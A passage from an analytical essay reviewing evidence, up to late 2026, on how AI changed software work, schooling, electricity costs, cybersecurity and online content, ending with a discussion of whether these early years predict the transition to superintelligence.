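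Demirer and colleagues blame the steps that still need people. A team that can write code instantly still has to decide what to build and whether it is safe to release. The researchers estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is low, at 0.25. At that value, in a simple model where the two count equally at the start, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only about 26%.

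Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck with different data. Using records from 718 firms, they compared those that adopted agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the amount of code by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, but they found no clear rise in completed work and could rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, cites records from 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster than output.

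Reviewing may get easier as models improve, and most of these studies end in spring 2026, before Fable 5. Until then, software workers saved time but their firms produced little more, as in the wider economy.

### Developers' jobs

Stanford HAI reported that employment of the youngest developers fell by nearly 20%. *What is really happening to jobs?*, an evidence review by SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that employment of older developers stayed fairly stable or grew, and that growth in coding-heavy occupations has slowed but remains positive.

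Job adverts for developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, which suggests employers still want programmers. But this growth followed a large fall after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and adverts don't show whether beginners get the jobs. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in engineering employment at firms that adopted agents, although their data can't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

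The simplest explanation is that agents now do the small, well-defined tasks that firms used to give beginners. Results from Microsoft complicate this. Junior engineers there had about 13% lower odds than mid-level engineers of trying GitHub's agent, but those who used agents gained more from them. A firm that judged staff by completed pull requests would have little reason to stop hiring juniors who use agents. It might still have reason to, since beginners' code needs review and reviewers are already short of time.

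The other explanations for young workers' losses, such as interest rates and remote work, apply to developers too. SIEPR notes that economists and some technology executives are skeptical when companies blame AI for layoffs, because some of those companies are cutting staff to pay for AI investments.

### What the work feels like

Many developers describe the change with excitement. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude (Fortune, 2026). On their way to work, Spotify engineers can use their phones to ask an agent to fix a bug, then release the fix before they arrive, according to Fortune (2026). A Microsoft engineer wrote, "I am never going back," and a developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

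These people are unusually keen. Cherny runs the product he was praising, and the Microsoft comments came from people who had attended a company event about agents. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 respondents found that developers' trust in AI was falling and that they were "willing but reluctant" to use it.

Some programmers miss the skill they are giving up. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that within weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding himself, with some help from autocomplete, to leaving about 80% to agents. He said that this hurt his ego a bit and that he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) argues that evaluating code has replaced writing it as the main skill, but people usually learn to evaluate code by writing a lot of it. One Microsoft respondent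 wondered how junior colleagues would develop a "sense" for code and know when an agent's answer was not the best one.

Employers have added to the pressure to use AI. The online shopping company Shopify told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation, and that teams must show why AI can't do a job before they ask to hire someone. Meta's target for some teams in the first half of 2026 was for 65% of engineers to use AI to write more than three-quarters of their code. Programmers who dislike working this way can't easily opt out, so high use at these companies is poor evidence that programmers are happy with it.

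Programmers also share less of their knowledge publicly than they used to. In 2024 Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to the chatbot or less use for it. When programmers ask a chatbot instead, the answer isn't posted where others with the same problem can find it.

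### Why software moved first

A programmer can often find out within seconds whether code works by running tests. Agents use the same tests to correct themselves, and AI companies use them to train models. This is probably the main reason software work changed so quickly, because the change slowed at the point where tests stop helping. Tests can't show whether a feature is worth building or whether the code will be easy to modify next year.

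Two other results from 2026 support this explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

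Code is also entirely digital, so an agent can read a whole project, change it and undo a mistake. Most office work is digital too, but software teams write down an unusual amount, while much of what other office workers need to know comes from meetings and phone calls.

Programmers can also fix the tools they use. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that a great many new public projects were tools for AI agents. A programmer at Anthropic who finds a problem with an agent can fix it that week, while a paralegal has to wait for a software company to notice the problem.

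Programmers don't need a licence to write most software, and errors in a web page rarely kill anyone. Firms can still be slow to adopt a tool because they usually want security and legal checks before they buy it, but an individual programmer can start with little more than a subscription. Use then spreads between colleagues. At Microsoft, the odds that an engineer would try GitHub's agent were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it, though this may be because similar people work together.

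Even in software, old habits slowed adoption. Robbes and colleagues found signs of coding agents in about 72% of public projects started after August 2025, but in only 26% of older ones. As with the electrification of factories that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, it is easier to start afresh than to convert what already exists.

The table gives a rough judgement of how far other occupations share these traits.

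| Occupation | Can a computer check the work? | Is the work digital? | Can users improve the tools? | Legal barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | Yes, if the proof is in a language such as Lean | Yes | Some can | Almost none |
| Data analysts | Partly, because a calculation can run and answer the wrong question | Yes | Often | Few |
| Bookkeepers | Partly, because accounts must balance | Mostly | Rarely | Tax and audit rules |
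| Translators | Hardly | Yes | Rarely | Few outside courts and hospitals |
| Lawyers | Only details, such as whether a cited case exists | Mostly | Rarely | Licences and liability |
| Nurses | No | No | Rarely | Strict |

Mathematics and data analysis come closest, and AI has already advanced furthest in mathematics. The list does not fully explain translation, where some customers accept unchecked work. AI can therefore change an occupation quickly even when nobody can measure its mistakes.

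### A preview of the pattern, a special case in speed

The evidence favours the special-case view on speed. Few occupations have all four traits, so most will probably change more slowly than software, which went from autocomplete to agents in four or five years. Software is still a useful guide to the order of events. Individuals sped up first, finished output rose much less, reviewing became the bottleneck, and beginners had the most trouble finding work.

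Data analysis and bookkeeping would best test whether other office work will follow software, because they share some but not all of its traits. If agents do most of the first drafts in both fields by the end of 2028, software was an early example of a general change in office work. If people in those fields still mostly use AI by asking a chatbot occasional questions, the missing traits matter. Within software, if releases start to grow as fast as commits, that would mean AI had begun to remove the human bottleneck as well.

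## Schools and universities, where students changed first

Students began using AI before their schools had decided whether to allow it, whereas software companies mostly wanted their programmers to use it. Some people think schools and universities are adapting to a new tool and making mistakes along the way. Others think students have moved ahead of them, so each new rule comes after habits have already formed. Both groups can cite the two largest school districts in the United States, which blocked ChatGPT, relented and then imposed wider bans in less than four years.

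### How fast students took it up

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American 13-to-17-year-olds who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024, according to beSpacific's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*. In Pew's autumn 2025 survey, 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork, according to *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). Part of that increase comes from a broader question, because the earlier figures covered only ChatGPT.

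In Britain the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, surveys about a thousand undergraduates each year. The share who used generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% to 88% in one year (Freeman, 2025, *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*) and then to 94% (Stephenson and Armstrong, *New HEPI and Kortext Report*). Kortext, which sponsors the survey, sells digital learning tools to universities and so has an interest in the result, but that interest can't easily explain a rise of 41 points in two years.

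RAND, an American research organisation, has tracked schools, and its newest student figures appear in Prothero (2026), *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*. The table also shows the share of British students who use AI at all, from The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* and Freeman. It includes RAND's figures for teachers as well, from CSBA's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI* and Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*.

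| Group | What they used AI for | Earlier surveys | Newest survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| US teenagers | Schoolwork | 13% in 2023, 26% in 2024 (ChatGPT only) | 54% in autumn 2025 (any chatbot) |
| UK undergraduates | Anything | 66% in the 2024 report, 92% in the 2025 report | 95% in December 2025 |
| UK undergraduates | Assessed work | 53% in the 2024 report, 88% in the 2025 report | 94% in December 2025 |
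| US middle-school students | Homework | 30% in May 2025 | 46% in December 2025 |
| US high-school students | Homework | 49% in May 2025 | 60% in December 2025 |
| US teachers of English, maths and science | Teaching or planning | 25% in 2023–24 | 53% in 2025 |

Teachers took up AI about as quickly as the teenagers they taught, but rules on its use came more slowly. In RAND's 2025 surveys, 54% of middle- and high-school students used AI for school, as did 53% of teachers in those grades.

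Most American teenagers used AI lightly, as most adults did. McClain and colleagues found that 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% did some of it that way and 23% a little. Most of the rest had not used one for schoolwork. All these surveys date from 2025 or earlier, before the much stronger models of 2026.

### Bans, reversals and new bans

Los Angeles schools banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same. The bans were short-lived, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was looking into looser rules. New York later set up an office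 for AI policy.

In March 2026 New York City proposed guidelines that sorted uses of AI like a traffic light. Almost everything students might do with AI fell under yellow, which left the decision to each teacher. Parents and teachers protested, the city shelved the draft, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted that it had "missed the mark". The district also paused software purchases over the summer.

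On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when most are 13. It covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). Older students get two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks. Up to 50,000 of them can also join supervised trials with strict limits, such as 15 minutes a week with a program that helps with close reading. The city made exceptions for students with disabilities, students learning English, and courses such as computer science.

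The ban also covers software that schools already had. The city will switch off the generative features of about 38 other products and drop any product whose AI it can't disable, as Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. On the same day, Los Angeles barred all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district devices for a year. Mills Rodrigo writes that the decision surprised even school officials.

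Neither district can control students' own phones or what students do at home. Blocking AI is hard even on school devices because companies are building it into so many digital tools, as Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. RAND also found that middle- and high-school students use general chatbots far more than special tutoring programs. The bans may therefore end much of the use that teachers can supervise but leave most of the homework use in place.

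Jean-Claude Brizard, a former head of Chicago's schools who now runs an education technology non-profit, called New York's decision a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects richer children to learn to use AI at home while poorer ones miss out. Kelly Clancy, who leads a parents' group that wants more caution, objected that the city would make high-school students "guinea pigs for big tech".

Most districts remain more permissive than New York and Los Angeles, though seven states enacted laws in 2026 on school devices and digital tools, including one in Utah that bars schools from grading students' work with AI. Estonia plans to introduce AI in schools but has also kept it away from younger children. Its education ministry is working with OpenAI on a platform for upper secondary schools only, so that younger children learn the basics first, according to EdSurge. New York, after changing its policy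 several times, now sets its cutoff at a similar age.

### Rules, detectors and examinations

While districts argued over access, most students had to work out for themselves how they were allowed to use AI. Only a third of American middle- and high-school students told RAND that their school had a rule about AI in homework. Most American public-school teachers also lacked formal guidance on using AI. In early 2026, 34% got no guidance from administrators and 48% got only informal guidance, according to Gallup.

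Many students defined cheating narrowly. Nearly 80% thought it was fine to have AI explain an assignment, and only 45% thought getting homework answers from AI was cheating (eSchool News, 2026). Even so, 59% of teenagers told Pew that students at their school cheated with AI at least somewhat often.

Teachers who suspect cheating can run an essay through a detector, a program that estimates whether AI wrote it. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of texts written by people. If a school used it to check 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI, it would flag 52 of those and 72 of the 800 honest ones, so most of the students under suspicion would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because it was too inaccurate. Later detectors are better, but even a low error rate produces many false alarms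 when a school checks every essay.

RAND found that 64% of high-school students worry that someone will accuse them of using AI to cheat. It did not ask how often teachers make false accusations, so its surveys can't show how well founded the fear is.

Supervised exams avoid the problem of proving that a student used AI. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a study of university courses, suggested that courses that mainly test memorised facts consider returning to traditional in-person exams. Some American universities seem to have done so. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that sales of blue books, the paper booklets for handwritten exams, had risen about 80% in two years at the student store in Berkeley, California.

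Passing an oral exam with someone else's ideas is even harder, because the examiner can ask follow-up questions. But examining a course of 300 students for 20 minutes each would take 100 hours.

In Britain, 65% of undergraduates surveyed by HEPI said their assessments had changed significantly because of AI, according to Durham University's *HEPI survey says AI use is now "near universal" amongst students*. Many also said their university's guidance and support were not keeping pace.

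### What experiments show about learning

Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the research in November 2026. Of the 1,686 papers on AI in education that they had collected, only 52 gave strong evidence of cause and effect, and most of the others were not designed to. The team examined 868 papers for its latest update. Of these, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 of those met its standard for strong evidence. Most of the new studies took place in universities, and only five tested students' use of AI in American schools. None of the 52 shows whether AI produces lasting gains.

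One of the largest trials took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes. Each class had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems.

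The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. Some classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third group of classes had a tutoring version of the chatbot, which had correct solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers, and instructions to give hints but not the answer. Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades. The table gives approximate scores, adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

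| | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

Students who used the plain chatbot scored about 50% higher on practice work than students who used textbooks, but 17% lower on the exam. The tutoring chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made no difference to exam scores.

The plain chatbot answered the practice problems correctly only about half the time, so it might have taught students mistakes. To check, the researchers looked at whether students did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem the chatbot tended to get wrong. Its logical errors made little difference to their results, and its arithmetic errors made a slight one. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". The message they sent most often was "What is the answer?",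 and they did not realise that they had learned less. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which gives students even less reason to work through the problems themselves.

An American experiment found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. Those students scored about 63% on a test without AI straight afterwards, compared with 56% for the others. A week later they still led, by about 54% to 50%.

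How students used AI seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it do the work wrote better essays at first but not a week later. However, only 9% of the AI users, roughly seven students, had it do the work, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

The two trials differ in the students' age, the subject and the task, so no single difference explains the results. They also differ in study time, which matters outside the laboratory. Both groups at Middlebury studied for about the same time, so the students who saved time on writing spent more of it reading. At home, a student can stop once the essay is done. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI and then did worse on a surprise test.

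The closest thing to a measurement of everyday use comes from an analysis of records from an online maths program in American schools and colleges. Students can easily paste a word problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that depends on a graph. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising word problems, relative to graph problems, and did worse on them in supervised tests. This suggests that some students let a chatbot do their practice and learned less. Because the study compares kinds of problem, it can't show how much students' maths declined overall.

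Mayor Zohran Mamdani defended New York's moratorium by saying that, apart from studies sponsored by AI companies, he had yet to see one showing benefits for elementary and middle school students (New York City Mayor's Office transcript). He was nearly right. In an American trial that Walker and colleagues review, an AI tutor helped middle-school students with the material they practised, but only when the program required three correct answers in a row before they moved on. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports promising results from British classrooms where human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages and approved the vast majority unchanged. However, Google took part in the research, which tested its model. There is also little strong evidence that AI harms young children, so the mayor chose caution without knowing what benefits students might miss.

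Teachers' own use of AI can also affect students. Walker and colleagues report a trial in which Turkish secondary teachers got an AI tool, used it mostly to produce materials, and accepted those materials with few changes. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told the students about the tool. Test scores did not change overall but fell in the classes of weaker teachers. At an American university, teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave students nearly twice as much feedback in the same time. The students revised their work better but did not do significantly better on a later test.

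### How students and teachers describe the change

Students have grown more worried about AI as they have used it more. Between February and December 2025, the share of American students who feared that it was harming their critical thinking rose from 48% to 68% in middle school and from 55% to 65% in high school. Young women worried more than young men, although they used AI just as much. Heather Schwartz, a RAND researcher, worries that AI does students' "first-draft thinking", the struggle of deciding how to begin.

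Teenagers are more hopeful about their own future with AI than adults are, including the young adults who have grown more wary of it since 2022. In Pew's survey, 36% of teenagers expected AI to affect them personally for the better over twenty years and 15% for the worse. One boy wrote that it could "help me learn things faster and better", and a girl wrote that it "destroys young people's minds and brains". Times Higher Education's *'Near universal' student AI use leading to 'polarised views'* (2026) reports that British undergraduates are similarly divided over whether AI is helping or hindering their learning.

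Many teachers have also become more cautious. Dan Meyer, who writes about teaching mathematics, said of the mood at a 2026 conference, "The party is sobering up" (Meyer, in *Highlights from Stanford's AI+Education Summit*). Kyle DeAngelis, a third-grade teacher in Harlem who campaigned for New York's moratorium, told Mills Rodrigo that the movement's speed had surprised him. His coalition also wants stricter limits on how staff use AI. Campaigners like him are not typical, since about half of American teachers in the main subjects were already using AI.

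### Overtaken so far

The evidence up to late 2026 favours the view that students changed faster than their schools. New York and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT and then relented before anyone had published a large trial, and New York's new ban followed protests by parents and teachers, when strong studies of young children were still rare. Institutions that learn from experience will sometimes reverse their decisions, but these reversals were not a response to new findings about learning.

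Students soon got used to AI, as Altman claimed people do with new tools, though many of them are uneasy about it. Schools did not, and after four years they still had no settled idea of what homework was for or what counted as cheating. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that institutions would change slowly. They also expect slow institutions to delay AI's effects, but this did not happen in education, because students do homework where schools can't supervise it. When an institution does not control the work, its slowness may only mean that the effects arrive unmanaged.

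Universities may prove the exception, because they can move assessment into an exam hall without anyone else's agreement, and most British students say assessment has already changed.

New York and Los Angeles have until the summer of 2027 to write longer-term policies. If those policies last two school years and most students can say what their school allows, the bans will look like a pause that let schools catch up. Supervised exams could show how much the delay hurt students' learning. If scores fall most in the subjects where a chatbot can easily do the homework, students will have adopted the tool and learned less as a result.

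## Effects on people who did not choose AI

Many adults never choose to use a chatbot, and predictions that daily life will change little imply that these people can carry on as before. Critics of those predictions answer that nobody can opt out of the electricity grid, the companies that hold their personal data, or what other people publish. Both sides can accept that AI affects non-users in these ways, but they disagree about whether the effects are large enough to matter.

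### Data centres and electricity bills

AI models run in data centres, warehouses of computers that also handle email, films and online shopping. A new data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Much of a bill pays for power lines and other equipment, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. A hypothetical utility that spends $100 million a year on its grid and sells a billion kilowatt-hours would need to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover grid costs. If a new data centre bought another 250 million kilowatt-hours and the utility had enough spare capacity to spend only $10 million more a year, the charge would fall to 8.8 cents. If the utility had to spend $50 million more, the charge would rise to 12 cents for everyone.

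Until about 2024, most places seem to have had enough spare electricity capacity for new data centres. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), which electricity companies fund, studied American data centres built between 2015 and 2024. Companies may build where power is already cheap, so simply comparing prices between places could mislead. EPRI therefore used the government's 1947 plan for interstate highways, which helps predict where data centres are but should have little other effect on today's prices once population and economic activity are taken into account. It estimated that doubling data-centre capacity cut residential electricity prices by 3.5%.

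Researchers without ties to the industry found that data centres had close to zero effect on household electricity bills. Two estimates from Rutgers University (2026) were a rise of 35 cents a month and a fall of $2, and either could be due to chance. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, cites Georgia Tech research that found a small average increase in some counties after their first data centre arrived. Bills did rise, but Latitude Media reports that the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory attributes much of the increase to ageing power lines and extreme weather.

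The exception is PJM, the grid that serves all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, along with Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in a future year, and customers bear the cost. USAFacts reports that the latest auction, for mid-2028 to mid-2029, came to $16.4 billion, and that the market's independent monitor attributed roughly $6.3 billion of this to data centres. The data centres' share is about $94 for the year for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses will pay part of it. According to an article in Fortune (2026), the monitor found that expected demand from data centres was a primary reason for $23 billion in price increases lasting until at least the end of 2028. Customers are therefore paying to supply data centres that companies have not yet finished and, in some cases, may never build.

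Forecasts for 2030 are higher still. ConsumerAffairs' *How much are data centers affecting your electric bill?* cites research forecasting that data centres and cryptocurrency mining will add about 8% to the average American household's bill, and more than 25% in some fast-growing areas. TechRadar's *Get ready for more bill rises* presents a 57% rise in wholesale power prices, the highest regional forecast, as a rise in energy bills. If wholesale power made up 40% of a household's bill, a 57% rise in its price would increase the bill by about 23%.

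### Water, land and the November votes

American data centres use a small share of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that they directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, less than half of what the country's public water systems supply in a day. That figure excludes the water used to generate their electricity, and companies have built many more data centres since. A single large centre can still strain a small town's supply. The country also has plenty of land for data centres, but the people next door to a building site bear nearly all of the noise and disruption.

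Those neighbours have started to vote on data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They backed restrictions in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres.

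Local measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents have organised, so these results do not represent national opinion. But in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, which suggests opposition extends well beyond the towns that voted.

Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes voters' anger over utility costs and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought such projects for years. In Texas, Democratic candidates attacked a sales-tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Taxpayers help pay for that exemption, including those who have never used a chatbot.

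Voters who blamed data centres for most of the past rise in their electricity bills were probably mistaken. Those who expected data centres to raise their bills in future had better evidence, especially in Ohio, which belongs to the PJM regional electricity market. A local ban does little to prevent these increases, because the town still buys power in the same regional market as towns that accept data centres. It does keep out the noise and protect the town's own land and water.

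### Stolen data

Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of the website Nippon.com, reports the first preliminary figures. The commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, and 830 in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In September it received 303, or about ten a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

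Records leaked since April covered a cumulative 260 million people. That is more than twice Japan's population because many people were caught in several leaks. The records came from ordinary companies. Within three days in late October, the discount store Don Quijote, the company that owns the Muji shops, a restaurant chain and All Nippon Airways all reported possible leaks.

There were probably fewer attacks than reports, because many companies keep customer data with the same outside suppliers and one break-in can produce many reports. On 13 November hackers attacked KARTE, a service run by the Japanese firm Plaid, and data leaked from about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). The evidence that AI caused the surge is indirect. Nippon.com says only that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

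In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. Security teams originally built this kind of software to test their own defences. Cheap AI models whose weights anyone can download, along with illegally resold access to other models, made the software inexpensive to run at scale.

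The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. In minutes, attackers can now find a forgotten password or key that might have gone unnoticed for years. This fits Mowshowitz's explanation that the earlier quiet came from people not yet using what AI could already do. Attackers also took up AI tools faster than companies fixed old weaknesses, so the institutional slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to delay AI's effects made this one worse.

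The advice is little comfort to non-users, who depend on other people for the protection that would stop nearly all of these attacks. A shopper can't install security updates on a retailer's servers, and she may not even know which outside company holds her address.

It may also stop being enough. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risk for every organisation.

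### The websites that went dark

The closest thing to a shared public experience of AI and security came on 21 October, with two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that in 2024 researchers found several bugs that had been in PHP for more than a decade, but left them alone because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, worked out how. Word leaked on social media on 20 October, and the foundation that maintains PHP had to release its fixes early.

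Many organisations took their sites down until they could install the fixes. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). The BBC also took sites down, and pages for its programmes *Doctor Who* and *The Traitors* were unavailable. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, closed several systems as a precaution, and some readers briefly lost access to some articles, according to the security firm Alion (2026).

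There were serious breaches, but they did much less damage than the mass hacking people had expected. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that attackers had made millions of attempts to exploit the flaw, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successes. Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described 24 compromised firewalls in four countries.

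The cybersecurity reporter Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry overreacted. The flaws proved harder to exploit than experts first thought, which supports the view that it did. But the precautions also left attackers with fewer targets, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Most people briefly lost access to some websites because of the precautions rather than an attack.

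In this case, news outlets reported AI's role straight away. Scripps News reported in a headline that websites had shut down "after AI finds flaw" (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026). Researchers had used AI to find the flaws and report them to PHP's maintainers, but a reader of the headline could easily conclude that AI had attacked the internet. The people whose data leaked in Japan had more reason to blame AI but less chance to, since companies that disclose a leak usually don't say which tools the hackers used.

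### Fakes, scams and machine-written pages

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms used AI-made advertisements, which voters saw whether or not those voters used AI themselves. AI makes an advertisement much cheaper to produce, but a campaign still has to pay to show it, so viewers may see more versions of an advertisement without seeing more advertising overall. No one can tell from the number of these advertisements whether they deceived anyone or changed a vote.

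The best evidence on deception dates from 2024. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The finding fits their general view of AI, and the tools have improved since, but it is a good reason not to treat every AI-made advertisement as a fraud.

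Scams cause more obvious harm. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of senior colleagues. Such cases do not show how common these scams are. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. The number of reports hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. More convincing scams could explain that rise, but so could other things, and the commission's totals do not separate scams that used AI from the rest.

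By late 2024, AI was writing about half of new English-language web articles, according to *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), and the share then levelled off. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran 65,000 articles through an AI detector to produce this estimate. Only about 14% of the articles in Google's search results were AI-written, so people searching the web saw far fewer of them than the overall share suggests. Detectors make mistakes, and these figures predate the stronger models of 2026.

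People are least likely to notice this kind of content. They do not recognise a successful fake, and a reader who finds an article bland has no reason to ask who wrote it. Surveys that ask people how AI has affected them will therefore miss much of the effect of this content, and some people will blame AI for bad articles written by humans.

### Whether ignoring AI is enough

The evidence up to late 2026 partly supports the normalcy prediction. People who ignored AI could carry on much as before, apart from a few websites going down for a day and higher electricity bills, which had risen mainly for other reasons. But ignoring AI did not keep their data safe, and those in the PJM region will still have to pay for new data centres. Japanese shoppers and people living near building sites were affected more than most.

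Electricity bills will provide the clearest test of whether non-users are paying noticeably for AI. They will be if household bills in the PJM region rise much faster by mid-2029 than those in similar regions with few data centres. For cyberattacks, Japan's monthly count of breach reports will help show whether the harm lasts. A fall back towards 200 during 2027, as companies fix old weaknesses, would mean that the autumn of 2026 was a harmful but temporary period of adjustment, while a count that stays several times higher would mean a lasting loss of security for people who never chose AI.

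## What the first years can and cannot predict about superintelligence

Most people got through the years from 2022 to 2026 with their jobs and routines intact, whether or not they used AI. Anyone who treats those years as a preview of life under superintelligence is relying on an argument like this:

1. The early years of AI felt gradual to most people.
2. The transition to superintelligence will resemble the early years in the ways that made them gradual.
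3. Therefore the transition to superintelligence will also feel gradual to most people.

The early years were broadly mild, though perhaps not for young people looking for a first office job. The claim that later years will resemble them is much harder to defend, because it depends on what made the early years mild. AI did parts of jobs rather than whole ones, organisations changed slowly, AI companies kept some of their strongest models from the public, and people had time to get used to each new ability. Altman counts mainly on people's adaptability, and Narayanan and Kapoor on the slowness of organisations. Any of these causes could weaken once AI can do an entire office job better than the person who holds it.

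### How steady improvement can feel sudden

If AI takes over a share *s* of someone's job without taking any of the worker's time, and the worker spends the freed hours doing more of the remaining work, output per worker rises to 1/(1−*s*) times what it was. The table shows what happens if AI takes over another tenth of the job every year.

| Year | Share of the job AI does | Output per worker | Growth since the year before | Workers needed to produce what 100 once did |
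|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.11 times | 11% | 90 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.25 times | 13% | 80 |
| 5 | 50% | 2 times | 20% | 50 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 times | 50% | 20 |
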